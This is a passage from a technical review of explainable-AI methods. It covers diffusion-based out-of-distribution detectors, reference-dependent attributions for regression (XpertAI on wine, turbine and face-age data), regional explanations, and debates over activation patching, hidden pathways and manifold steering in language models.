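Newer detectors use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, compared 13 detectors on 12 pairs of image datasets, treating one dataset in each pair as familiar. The score is the chance that a detector rates a random unfamiliar image as more unusual than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5. A diffusion model's likelihood averaged 0.584, DiffPathV2 (2025) averaged 0.810, EigenScore (2026) averaged 0.838, and the new method, DUO, averaged 0.897.

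A common approach is to add noise to an image, let the model remove it, and treat a large error as a sign that the image is unfamiliar. Javid and colleagues proved that an unfamiliar input can have a smaller error than familiar ones. Suppose the familiar data lie on two parallel sheets. With enough noise, an input no longer shows which sheet it came from, so the model's best estimate is halfway between them. An unfamiliar input that started halfway between the sheets then has a smaller error than the familiar ones. An autoencoder's reconstruction error may therefore be a misleading test of which inputs are realistic. DUO adds a measure of how strongly the network's internal features respond to small changes in the noisy image, which can still reveal an unfamiliar input between the sheets.

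DUO separates CIFAR-10 from house numbers almost perfectly (0.986), but it does little better than guessing when CIFAR-100 is the familiar data and photographs of faces are the unfamiliar data (0.544). An explanation method usually has to make a harder distinction than either of these, because a photograph with one grey patch, or a record with one value from another person, can be much closer to the data than house numbers are to CIFAR-10. On pairs of similar datasets, DUO averaged 0.835.

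### What an explainer still has to choose

Even with better estimators, someone would have to choose a scale, a threshold and a reference dataset. The scale matters because the embeddings of Llemma7B have a median dimension of 4,096 at small distances and 11 at larger ones. Results can also be sensitive to the threshold, as ManifoldShap's were in the example of two correlated features. The reference dataset determines which images count as off-manifold. House numbers are real photographs, and they are off-manifold only in relation to CIFAR-10. Similarly, a hospital that buys a model has to decide whether the developer's training records or its own patients define what is realistic.

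How to treat rare cases is the most troubling of these choices, because a threshold can exclude real people. In the example of the two thermometers, suppose that 99 percent of readings come from a laboratory with an average temperature of 20 degrees and 1 percent from a freezer with an average of −20, both with a standard deviation of 1 degree. The densest region that holds 98 percent of the data runs from about 17.4 to 22.6 degrees. It contains 99 percent of the laboratory readings and none from the freezer, although every freezer reading is real. Enlarging the region to hold 99.9 percent of the data brings in most of the freezer readings but still leaves out about 6 percent of them, compared with 0.04 percent of the laboratory readings.

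Density also depends on how much a group varies. If the freezer kept its temperature to within a thousandth of a degree, its peak density would be ten times the laboratory's, and the 98 percent region would include almost every freezer reading. A rare group is therefore most likely to be left out of the region when its members differ a lot.

ManifoldShap requires the region to contain the input being explained, so it could not explain an excluded freezer reading. One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group, so that the region keeps 98 percent of the laboratory readings and 98 percent of the freezer readings. But this works only if someone knows the groups exist and has enough records of the smaller one. A broken sensor that reads −20 in a warm room would produce the same cluster of points as the freezer, so no density estimate could distinguish them.

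## What makes a wine excellent and why a turbine underperforms

An estimate of the data manifold helps identify realistic inputs, but a question often concerns only some of them. Someone who asks why a model rates a wine as excellent may want to know how it differs from a good wine rather than a terrible one. Questions like this are common for regression models, whose output may be a price, an age or an amount of power.

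### Reference values in regression

Asking why a classifier labelled an image "cat" means asking why the image is on the cat side of the decision boundary. A predicted price of 1,200 dollars has no such boundary, so Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, argue that the user should specify a reference value. "Why 1,200 dollars and not 0?" is a different question from "why 1,200 dollars and not the usual 1,000?" If the user doesn't specify a reference, the explanation uses the one built into the method. Sarpong and Commey list an input of all zeros and the population average among the common reference points.

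Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues illustrate this with an auction in which two people bid 1,100 and 900 and the price is the higher bid. With a reference of 0, the Shapley values are 650 for the first bidder and 450 for the second, because either bid alone would have raised the price well above 0. If the seller won't accept less than 1,000, the amount to explain is the 100 above that, and the first bidder gets credit for all of it. Training a classifier to predict whether the price is above 1,000 would not solve the problem, because its output would not be an amount of money.

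*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) tests explanation methods on a network that forecasts the Lorenz-63 system, a small set of equations with chaotic, weather-like behaviour. It also concludes that the reference determines which question an attribution answers.

### Splitting a prediction into ranges

XpertAI, by Letzgus and colleagues, lets the user choose the reference after the model has made its prediction. It divides the output y into ranges of width τ and assigns a "range expert" to each. Expert m reports how much of its own range the output fills:

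$$z_m=\min\big(\max(y-(m-1)\tau,\,0),\,\tau\big),\qquad m=1,2,3,\dots$$

If y = 57 and τ = 20, the first three experts output 20, 20 and 17, and any others output 0. The outputs add up to y as long as y is never negative, which can be ensured by adding a constant.

A query is a weighted sum of the experts, q = Σ w_m z_m. To ask "why above 40?", the user gives the third expert a weight of 1 and the others 0, so the amount to explain is 17. To ask "why above 20?", the user includes the second expert as well, and the amount is 37. If the explanation method is linear, and its attributions for each expert add up to that expert's output, then the attributions E for any query add up to q:

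$$\sum_i E(q,x)_i=\sum_m w_m\sum_i E(z_m,x)_i=\sum_m w_m z_m=q.$$

Letzgus and colleagues call this property "conservation". Because of the linearity, one can also explain each expert once and combine the results for any later query.

With two experts of width 1,000, the auction's Shapley values split as follows:

| Part of the price | First bidder | Second bidder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,000 | 550 | 450 |
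| Above 1,000 | 100 | 0 |
| Total | 650 | 450 |

The ordinary explanation contains the seller's answer but mixes it with a much larger amount that the seller did not ask about.

For Integrated Gradients, the experts divide up the path from the baseline to the input. The third expert has the same slope as the model where the model's output is between 40 and 60, and a slope of zero elsewhere, so its attributions come only from that part of the path. Each expert's attributions add up to its output only if the model's output at the baseline is 0. If it is 30, the attributions for the three experts add up to 0, 10 and 17, which together account only for the rise from 30 to 57.

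### Why layer-wise relevance propagation needs a surrogate

Letzgus and colleagues also used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which explains a neural network by working backwards from its output. LRP divides the output among the neurons in the layer below in proportion to their contributions, then does the same for each of those neurons until it reaches the input. In its simplest form, neuron j receives the relevance

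$$R_j=\sum_k\frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{i}a_i w_{ik}}\,R_k,$$

where a_j is its activation, w_jk is the weight connecting it to neuron k in the layer above, and R_k is the relevance of neuron k. If two neurons contributed 3 and 1 to a neuron with a relevance of 8, they receive 6 and 2. The whole explanation takes one pass forwards through the network and one pass back, so it is fast even for large networks.

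This procedure doesn't work directly with range experts, because they all depend on the single number y. The third expert's 17 would pass back to y and then divide among the layers below in the same proportions as before, giving the ordinary explanation multiplied by 17/57. Integrated Gradients avoids this because it evaluates the model at many inputs along the path and can separate out those whose output is in the right range.

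For LRP, Letzgus and colleagues therefore train a surrogate that predicts each expert's output directly from activations inside the network, bypassing y. If s_m is the surrogate's prediction for expert m, the training loss is

$$\ell(s_m,z_m)=\begin{cases}\max(0,s_m)&\text{if } z_m=0\\ |s_m-z_m|&\text{if } 0<z_m<\tau\\ \max(0,\tau-s_m)&\text{if } z_m=\tau.\end{cases}$$

Any error counts within the expert's range. Outside it, the surrogate's prediction only has to fall on the correct side, and a final step clips the prediction to between 0 and τ.

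A surrogate can match the experts' outputs and still use different features from the original model. To reduce this risk, Letzgus and colleagues randomly switch off activations during training, so the surrogate must also match the experts when information is missing. They also recommend the simplest surrogate that can learn the task.

Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues had already found that a retrained network can differ greatly from the original. They trained a network to predict the energy of molecules in their most stable shape, then retrained it with a new reference value. The average error was 0.017 electronvolts for the original network and 0.015 for the retrained one. When they stretched one bond in a molecule, the original predicted an energy change of 1.45 electronvolts and the retrained network predicted 2.46. Both networks correctly predicted that stretching the bond makes the molecule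 less stable, but their predictions differed by about 60 times the average error on ordinary molecules.

As an alternative to retraining, the same paper proposed rewriting the network's last layers without changing its outputs. On five small datasets, this reduced the explanations' squared error relative to Shapley values by more than 22 percent, compared with ordinary LRP scores scaled to the new reference. Retraining reduced the error by 17 percent. Rewriting is safer because it leaves the function unchanged, but it requires the network to end in a particular pair of layers.

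### Wine, wind turbines and faces

The wine study used a public dataset of about 1,700 Spanish red wines with average ratings from thousands of tasters. A small network predicted each wine's rating from features such as price, year, acidity, region, winery and name, and accounted for about 70 percent of the variation in ratings. Letzgus and colleagues called a wine good if the network's output was in the top 10 percent and excellent if in the top 1.5 percent. They explained the excellent wines with Integrated Gradients and three range experts.

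Price was by far the most important feature in the ordinary explanation. It was also the most important for the lowest range expert, but mattered much less for the middle one. For the highest expert, price contributed almost nothing, and the other features together mattered much more. Letzgus and colleagues therefore advise shoppers to avoid cheap bottles if they want a decent wine, but to ask a wine seller if they want an excellent one.

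The evidence doesn't fully support the advice. All three explanations are of excellent wines. The lowest expert covers the part of the path where the network's output is low, but the inputs there are mixtures of an excellent wine and the baseline, not real poor wines. If "top 1.5 percent" refers to the share of wines, there are also only about 25 excellent ones. The network's inputs also include the winery and the name of the wine, so the price adds less information when the estate is famous. A shopper who has never heard of the estate might still find the price useful.

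The turbine study has a stronger test, because Letzgus and colleagues simulated the fault themselves and so knew the right answer. They took about 50,000 ten-minute records from a 2-megawatt turbine and simulated yaw misalignment, a common fault in which the turbine doesn't face directly into the wind. They multiplied the power output by the cube of the cosine of a random angle of up to 15 degrees, unless the wind was strong enough for full power. An angle of 15 degrees removes about 10 percent of the output. They then trained a network on the altered records and used five experts, one for each operating range of the turbine.

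Ordinary LRP systematically overestimated the losses from misalignment, while LRP with XpertAI was on average much closer to the true losses. This is good evidence that range experts can improve LRP. However, the operator could answer the question more simply by running the network twice for the same wind conditions, once with the actual angle and once with an angle of 0. Only one feature changes, both inputs are realistic, and the difference in output is the network's estimate of the loss. XpertAI is more useful when the user can name a reference output but not a reference input.

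The third study used a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. In the earlier paper by Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues, the explanations had already changed with the reference age. For a 96-year-old, nearly all facial features contributed when the reference age was 10, but mainly the area around the eyes contributed when it was 80. For a baby in a hat, the hat became more important at higher reference ages, possibly because the network responded to it as if it were white hair.

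Letzgus and colleagues used XpertAI to examine people whose predicted age was above 77. The expert for this range gave the mouth area negative scores, meaning that the mouth lowered their predicted age. Strong positive scores had masked this effect in the ordinary explanation. To check it, the researchers replaced either the eyes or the mouth with those of the dataset's average face, which looks younger. Replacing the eyes consistently lowered the predicted age, but replacing the mouth raised it for many people.

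A face with someone else's mouth is not a realistic photograph, so some of the increase could come from the editing. Editing probably doesn't explain all of it, because the same kind of edit to the eyes had the opposite effect. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* also emphasises the sign of an attribution. In its forecasts, the families of methods differed most clearly in sign, which is lost when only the sizes of attributions are averaged.

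### How large the gains are

Letzgus and colleagues measured faithfulness with a version of the deletion test. They replaced an input's features with those of another record whose output was near the reference value, starting with either the highest- or the lowest-ranked features. A better ranking makes the output change more unevenly, which gives a higher score. The table lists the improvement over ordinary explanations for inputs in the top range of each dataset. The digits are images of 4, 5 and 6 placed on a scale from 0 to 1. Each digit occupies part of the scale, and its rotation determines its position within that part.

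| Dataset | LRP | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | +50.7% | +7.2% |
| Wine | +19.8% | +10.6% |
| Friedman (synthetic) | +12.6% | +1.9% |
| California housing | +2.5% | +9.7% |
| Diabetes | +3.8% | +4.4% |

Every score improved, but several gains were small. The largest were for LRP, which has no baseline to adjust, while Integrated Gradients already used the average input as its baseline. In a further test on the digits, nine experts raised LRP's score from 0.49 to 0.78. Integrated Gradients scored 1.32 there without experts and 1.36 with them. For someone who can use either method, switching from LRP to Integrated Gradients would therefore have helped more than adding experts to LRP.

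The comparison also favours XpertAI, because the test uses a reference value that the ordinary explanations did not take into account. A fairer comparison would use Integrated Gradients with a path that starts at a real record near the reference value, such as a good wine. The test also mixes features from two records, so its scores can depend on the model's outputs for unrealistic inputs.

The user has to choose the number of experts. Letzgus and colleagues suggest using knowledge of the problem, such as a turbine's operating ranges, or looking for where the network's activations change as the output rises. On the digits, XpertAI improved the scores with three, five, six and nine experts, even when the ranges didn't line up with the three digits. With six experts, however, the score for Integrated Gradients barely rose, from 1.22 to 1.23.

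A more basic limitation is that the ranges depend only on the model's output. A turbine can produce the same power when well aligned in a moderate wind as when poorly aligned in a slightly stronger one, so both cases belong to the same range. The ranges don't exclude unrealistic inputs either. Under model C, 2·x1 − x2, the impossible thermometer readings 40 and 30 fall in the same range as two readings of 50.

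### Regions defined by features

Other methods divide the data by its features, so they can describe each region in words. *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) introduced MUSE, which summarises a classifier as two levels of if-then rules. The outer rules define groups, such as people who smoke and don't exercise, and the inner rules describe how the model classifies people in each group. The user can choose the features for the outer rules. MUSE searches for a small set of rules that agree with the model on a dataset, cover most of the cases and rarely overlap.

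Lakkaraju and colleagues used MUSE to explain a neural network trained on records of about 33,000 people to diagnose depression. MUSE's rules had an average of 10 conditions each and matched the network's answer for about 80 percent of people. Rival methods needed at least 20 conditions per rule to do as well.

In a user study, 33 participants answered questions about the network's behaviour using rules from one of three methods. Those with MUSE's rules were right 94.5 percent of the time and averaged 160 seconds per question, while the other two groups were right 89.2 and 83.7 percent of the time and took longer. Another 11 participants, who received rules whose outer features matched the question, were right 98.3 percent of the time and took 78 seconds. This suggests that an explanation is easier to use when its region is chosen to fit the question. But the study marked answers against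 the rules rather than the network, so if the two disagree for a fifth of people, someone can read the rules perfectly and still be wrong about the network.

In *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024) choose regions where attribution methods agree. They compare partial dependence (the average output for each value of one feature), SHAP and permutation importance. These methods disagree because of interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. Partial dependence leaves interactions out, SHAP divides each one equally among the features involved, and permutation importance counts it in full for each feature.

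Laberge and colleagues' simplest example is a model that returns x0 if x1 ≥ 0 and x2 otherwise, with independent features spread evenly between −1 and 1. On their scale, the importance of x1 is 0 under partial dependence, 0.04 under SHAP and 0.17 under permutation importance. They used a decision tree to find the split that best reduces interactions. The tree split the data at x1 = 0.02, very close to the true boundary of 0, and the three methods then agreed closely on each side.

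The example also shows a problem with explaining a single case against the whole dataset. If x1 is positive, the model returns x0, so small changes to x2 have no effect, yet the Shapley value of x2 is a quarter of x2. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel argue that local Shapley values and LIME do not reliably identify locally important features, even when the features are independent and the calculations are exact.

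Laberge and colleagues tested their trees on 60 models across six datasets. On census data, every tree for a random forest first separated married from unmarried people. Being older lowered the predicted chance of a high income for married people but raised it for unmarried people, a difference that a single explanation of the whole dataset would obscure. On hourly bicycle rentals, the trees always separated working days from other days first. Rentals peaked at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days.

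Disagreement can also fall just because a model's output varies less within a small region, which makes all attributions smaller. Laberge and colleagues found that even random splits reduced disagreement, so they also compared their trees with ordinary decision trees that grouped cases with similar model outputs. The ordinary trees produced the smallest attributions but reduced disagreement less than their own trees did. This suggests that a model can reach similar outputs in different ways, which matters for XpertAI too, although the study didn't test range experts.

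Agreement among the three methods doesn't show that an explanation suits the data. All three combine values from different records, as the marginal rule does. Model C has no interactions, so the methods would agree on it without any splits, even though they would all rely on pairs of thermometer readings that never occur.

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to this second source of disagreement. It can choose regions where marginal and conditional explanations agree because the features are nearly independent. For a model of bicycle rentals, the disagreement between marginal and conditional feature importance fell to 26 percent of its original value after one level of splits, 6 percent after two and 3 percent after three.

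These percentages don't correct for the shrinking of attributions in small regions. In the thermometer example, dividing evenly spread temperatures into eight equal ranges reduces the average squared disagreement within each range to 1/64 of its original value, or less than 2 percent. The disagreement falls only because the attributions are smaller. The readings are just as dependent within each range as before, and for model C, the marginal effect of x2 is still negative and the conditional effect is still positive.

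GRANITE works best when a feature's effect changes abruptly, as between working days and weekends. If the effect changes smoothly, as with temperature, GRANITE may need so many regions that the explanation becomes hard to follow. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) instead builds regions into the model itself, giving each feature a separate curve in each region. When two features interact, each tends to split on the other, which counts the interaction twice, so the method keeps only some of the splits.

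In *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, Laberge and Ahmad combine features instead of dividing the data. They prove that if no interactions remain between the groups, the same explanation is best by every faithfulness measure in their framework. But grouping makes the explanation less detailed. If the hour and the type of day form one group, they share a score, and the explanation no longer separates their effects.

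## Interventions that push a network into unnatural states

Choosing a region of the data determines which inputs an explanation covers. Researchers who study how a network computes its answers also change the numbers passed between its layers, and the resulting vectors can be as unrealistic as a spliced record. This is harder to notice, because nobody can tell by looking at a list of 4,000 numbers whether it could have come from a real input.

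### Copying part of one run into another

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains activation patching using the example of a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A researcher runs the model on this prompt and saves the activation of one component, such as a layer. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", but replaces the same component's activation with the saved one. If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the component appears to carry the landmark's location. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the activation changed the output.

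One activation can carry many kinds of information, so researchers often copy only the part that lies along one direction. If a is the saved activation, b is the activation in the new run and v is a vector of length 1, the patched activation is

$$b+(v\cdot a-v\cdot b)\,v.$$

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds the direction v by training it, with the network held fixed, until patching along v changes the answers as intended. The usual score is the share of patches that produce the intended answer.

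### Why patched activations leave the natural range

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that such patches can easily create activations that no input produces. Suppose a layer has two numbers and its natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin. Copying the first coordinate of one natural activation, (0.9, 0.1), into another, (0.1, 0.9), gives (0.9, 0.9), which is 1.27 from the origin and so outside the disc. If the activations are spread evenly over the disc, about 9 percent of patches between randomly chosen pairs fall outside it.

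The result holds for almost any shape, because every patch stays inside a set only if the set contains every combination of the values that its coordinates can take. Among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes meets this condition. ManifoldShap likewise guarantees zero credit to an unused feature only when the region is a box.

Grant and colleagues also measured how far three methods push activations from natural ones in Llama-based language models. The first is a version of DAS, the second adds the difference between two groups' average activations, and the third replaces an activation with an imperfect copy from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds activations from a few learned features. They used the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that the points in one cloud must move to match another. All three methods produced activations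 further from the natural ones than a comparison set of natural activations was. Grant and colleagues stress that this divergence alone doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong.

### The dispute over dormant pathways

Makelov and colleagues had already described a way for a patch to give the right answer for the wrong reason. Their smallest example is a network that returns its input x. It has three hidden units with activations (x, 0, x), and its output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. The first unit is disconnected, because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, because it would affect the output but is always 0. Only the third carries the signal. Here is what happens when one patches from an input of 5 into an input of 1:

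| Patch | Hidden activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Equal mix of the first and second units | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The mixed direction passes the test although neither of its units carries the signal. The disconnected unit differs between the two inputs, and the patch transfers part of that difference to the dormant unit. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

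They then looked for the same effect in GPT-2, an early language model, using unfinished sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. In one example, Mary and John visit a store, John hands some milk to somebody, and the model has to supply the name "Mary". Earlier research had found that some of the model's components indicate whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later components use this signal to choose the other name. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction for the signal in the residual stream, which is the running total of layer outputs that later layers read, and another in the hidden layer of an MLP block that seemed to play almost no part in the task. A fall of more than 100 percent in the table means that the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.

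| What they copied | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP layer has 3,072 dimensions, and the next step reduces them to 768, so at least three-quarters of them are disconnected, which leaves plenty of room for such mixtures. The most telling result is that copying one direction had a large effect, while copying the whole layer had almost none. Copying the whole layer gives it an activation that it really produces for another sentence, but copying one direction doesn't.

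Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, repeated the GPT-2 experiment in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They got similar figures, with 4 percent of answers changed in the MLP layer and 70 percent in the residual stream, but they consider a direction that changes 4 percent of answers a failed search, not an illusion. They also object to measuring the fall in preference, because the preference of an almost undecided model can halve without any visible effect. That objection hardly applies here, because GPT-2 favoured the right name by odds of about 33 to 1, and a 46.7 percent fall in the log-odds would lower them to roughly 6 to 1.

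Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to another experiment, on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction that always produces one memorised answer would pass this test.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for an illusion rejects faithful directions. The test removes the disconnected part of a direction and checks whether the patch still works. In the three-unit network, they applied it to the third unit, which Makelov and colleagues had called faithful, and the output rose from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. But the patching formula needs a vector of length 1, and their calculation leaves the remaining part of the direction shorter than that. With the length restored, the output is 5. It is also 5 for the supposedly illusory direction, because the network has a single output and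 removing the disconnected part leaves the same direction in both cases. Without restoring the length, the illusory direction does better than the third unit, with an output of 2.6. Wu and colleagues are right that the test is unreliable here, but the reason is that it can't tell the two directions apart, which is not the reason they give. GPT-2's MLP layer has 768 outputs, which makes the test more informative.

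Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels "faithful" and "illusory" are artificial in the small network, because rotating the axes used to describe its hidden layer would swap them. In GPT-2, the same rotation would require mixing numbers from different components, which they consider implausible.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Even the faithful patch in the small network creates an unnatural state, (1, 0, 5). Its first and third numbers differ, while in natural activations they are equal. This doesn't affect the output because the first unit is disconnected. Grant and colleagues call such divergence harmless. More generally, a change is harmless to a claim about a later computation if that computation gives the same result with or without the change. The same change could still undermine a claim about an individual step within the computation.

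Divergence is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive for natural inputs but affects the patched output. Grant and colleagues constructed a network with three hidden units that answers "A" if any of them is active. Natural A inputs activate the first or second unit, and natural B inputs activate none. Adding the average difference between A and B to one of the B activations changes the answer to "A", but only by activating the third unit, which no natural input does. Adding the same difference to another B activation changes the answer by activating the first unit, as some natural A inputs do. Because both patches produce the answer "A", they would count as equally good evidence if judged by success rate alone.

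They then moved the patched activation to the nearest mixture of natural A activations. The network no longer answered "A", which they took as confirmation that the unnatural state had caused the answer. But this mixture is the midpoint between the two A activations, and no input produces the midpoint either.

A patch can also have an effect only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, the patched network outputs "A" when a signal from elsewhere is below 0.75, and a third answer, "C", when the signal is above that. Without the patch, no signal below 1 produces "C". A researcher who tested only signals below 0.75 would miss the change to "C".

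To keep patched activations closer to natural ones, Grant and colleagues added a term to the training of DAS. For each patch, they average the natural activations that have the properties the patched one is supposed to have. If ĥ is the patched activation and h* is this average, the added loss is

$$\tfrac12\|\hat h-h^*\|^2-\tfrac12\cos(\hat h,h^*),$$

which penalises distance from the average and a difference in direction. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small weight on this term reduced the divergence without lowering accuracy. In an artificial task with ten classes, training on this term alone cut the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99 percent either way.

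Less divergent directions also worked better on classes that DAS had not seen. Across 30 training runs, divergence accounted for 73 percent of the variation in accuracy on the new classes. Those runs used three kinds of training, so other differences between the kinds of training may explain part of the association. The added term reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence, and Grant and colleagues say they have no general way to tell the two apart.

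### Hidden pathways with a known answer

Testing a method for telling them apart requires cases with a known answer. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, made such cases by planting hidden pathways in four language models: GPT-2, two sizes of Pythia and Qwen2.5-7B. The models had to choose between "is" and "are", or between "he" and "she". Each planted unit responds only when a certain combination of activations exceeds the highest value seen on any test prompt. The unit therefore stays inactive on all the test prompts and doesn't change the model's answers to them, but a patch can activate it.

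Liu and Chen ran about 1.4 million interventions, then repeated the calculation with the planted units switched off. If a successful intervention no longer gave the intended answer, it had worked through the wrong mechanism. Three kinds of planted pathway push individual neurons outside their natural range. A fourth spreads its effect over 128 neurons and keeps each one within its natural range, so only the combination is unnatural.

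They scored several detectors on how well they identified patches that succeeded through the wrong mechanism. Some detectors measure how far the patched activation is from natural ones. They use the distance to the nearest natural activation, the distance to a flat surface fitted through the natural activations near it (local PCA), or the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the data vary in each direction. Grant and colleagues' detector adds the off-manifold part of the patched activation to natural activations and checks whether the output changes.

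Liu and Chen's own detector, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), looks at later layers instead. It reruns the patched model while holding each later neuron within the range seen in natural runs that give the same answer. If L is the patched model's preference for one answer over the other and L′ is the preference with these limits in place, then

$$\mathrm{HPC}=\frac{\max\big(0,\ \mathrm{sign}(L)\,(L-L')\big)}{\text{median natural } |L|}.$$

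A high value means the answer depended on neurons outside their natural range. A variant moves each later layer's activations onto a surface fitted to nearby natural ones before applying the limits. The table shows the lowest and highest scores across the models and tasks, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Detector | Pathways visible in single neurons | Pathways visible only in combinations |
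|---|---|---|
| Local PCA distance | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Grant and colleagues' detector | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| HPC | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| HPC with local surface | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance from the natural activations was often worse than guessing at telling wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones, because the wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to those activations. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking shift change the answer, while a genuine success often needs a larger shift. Reducing divergence, as the added loss does, therefore can't rule out a hidden pathway. The software library *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) is for studying reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. It uses Mahalanobis distance to flag unreliable patches, and the poor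 results for distance are a reason to be cautious about it.

HPC scores high in the middle column partly because it checks for exactly the kind of activity those pathways produce. The last column is the harder test, and no detector passed it on every model and task.

DAS was good at finding the planted pathways. On the "he" or "she" task, when DAS trained on a model with pathways visible in single neurons, 81 to 100 percent of its successes came mostly through them. On the "is" or "are" task in GPT-2, where the natural signal is strong, the share was at most 7 percent. Adding a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers cut the share on the GPT-2 pronoun task from nearly all to under 5 percent, while the success rate fell only from 94 to 98 percent to 87 to 89 percent. But when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions that carry the real signal, at least 92 percent of its remaining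 successes on this task still came through the planted pathways, even with the penalty.

Planted pathways show that an intervention can succeed through the wrong mechanism, but they don't show how often this happens in ordinary models. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8 percent of the successes of ordinary interventions depended heavily on neurons outside their natural range. The exception was DAS in Qwen2.5-7B when it was barred from the main directions. About 30 percent of its successes on the "is" or "are" task looked suspicious, though nobody knows the true mechanism there. This check for out-of-range neurons caught 80 to 94 percent of wrong-mechanism successes through the more visible planted pathways, but at most 2.6 percent through those that keep each neuron in range. The check could therefore miss pathways of the second kind even if they were common in ordinary models.

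### What an unnatural state can reveal

Wu and colleagues would regard well-supported examples of Makelov's effect as "interesting evidence of latent causal structure" rather than a reason for worry. Patching leaves the network's weights unchanged, so if a patch changes the output, the patched activation is really connected to it. That connection may be enough for someone who wants to control the model. Liu and Chen also accept that an unnatural state may be fine for showing that changing a direction is enough to change behaviour.

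But most patching studies claim that the network uses the direction to process ordinary inputs. The dormant unit in the three-unit network is 0 for every possible input, so the network never uses the unit's connection, and the unit can't explain why any two inputs get different outputs.

For a large language model, "dormant" means only that a direction hardly varied on the prompts someone tried. GPT-2's dormant direction might matter for other kinds of text. Liu and Chen estimated each neuron's natural range from the same sentence templates they patched. A pathway is therefore hidden only relative to a set of inputs, and finding one could be a useful warning about inputs outside that set. To show that the network uses it, a researcher would have to find real inputs that activate it.

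A successful patch in an unexpected direction doesn't prove that there is a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the strongest component of Pythia-6.9B's activations, and it still succeeded on 24 to 33 percent of examples. None of those 2,232 successes relied heavily on neurons outside their natural range. This fits Wu and colleagues' view that networks spread information over many directions, although the check could have missed unnatural combinations of neuron activations.

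### Steering along a curve

Steering controls a model by changing its activations, usually by adding a fixed vector, which moves an activation in a straight line. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Steering Works* that stronger steering increases a model's preference for the target concept but makes its text less coherent and relevant. They explain the decline by supposing that the activations leave an activation manifold, the region where activations from ordinary inputs lie. Their curves fit the data well, but Xu and colleagues assume that the manifold exists and don't measure how far the activations are from it.

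In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) estimated such a manifold. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions like "What is four days after Monday?", averaged the activations for each correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. For the days of the week, the curve is a loop. They fitted a similar curve to the model's output probabilities.

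A straight line between two days cuts across the loop. If the seven days were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday would be 0.22 from the centre and at least 0.8 from every day. In the experiment, steering along the straight line made the probability jump between days that aren't neighbours, while steering along the curve moved it through Tuesday and Wednesday in order.

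The table compares the two paths on four tasks. The correlations measure how closely distances between activations match distances along the output curve. The deviations measure how far the outputs move from that curve during steering, so lower values are better.

| Task | Correlation, curve | Correlation, line | Deviation, curve | Deviation, line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
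| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Part of this follows from how Wurgaft and colleagues built the curves, since they used the known order of the days to fit both. The path from Monday to Thursday passes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, so we should expect the model to give those answers along the way. The activations also come from layer 28 of 32, where they are likely to resemble the output.

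Wurgaft and colleagues also ran a test in the opposite direction, which depends less on the fitted activation curve. They chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the activations they found matched the fitted activation curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the figures were only 0.47 and 0.24. The search stayed within the main dimensions of the natural activations, which also favours natural-looking answers. The results are still good evidence that the curved arrangement affects the output.

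The method also worked on a small network that predicts video frames of a car on a hill. Steering along a straight line produced blurred or ambiguous images of the car, while steering along the curve moved the car smoothly up the slope.

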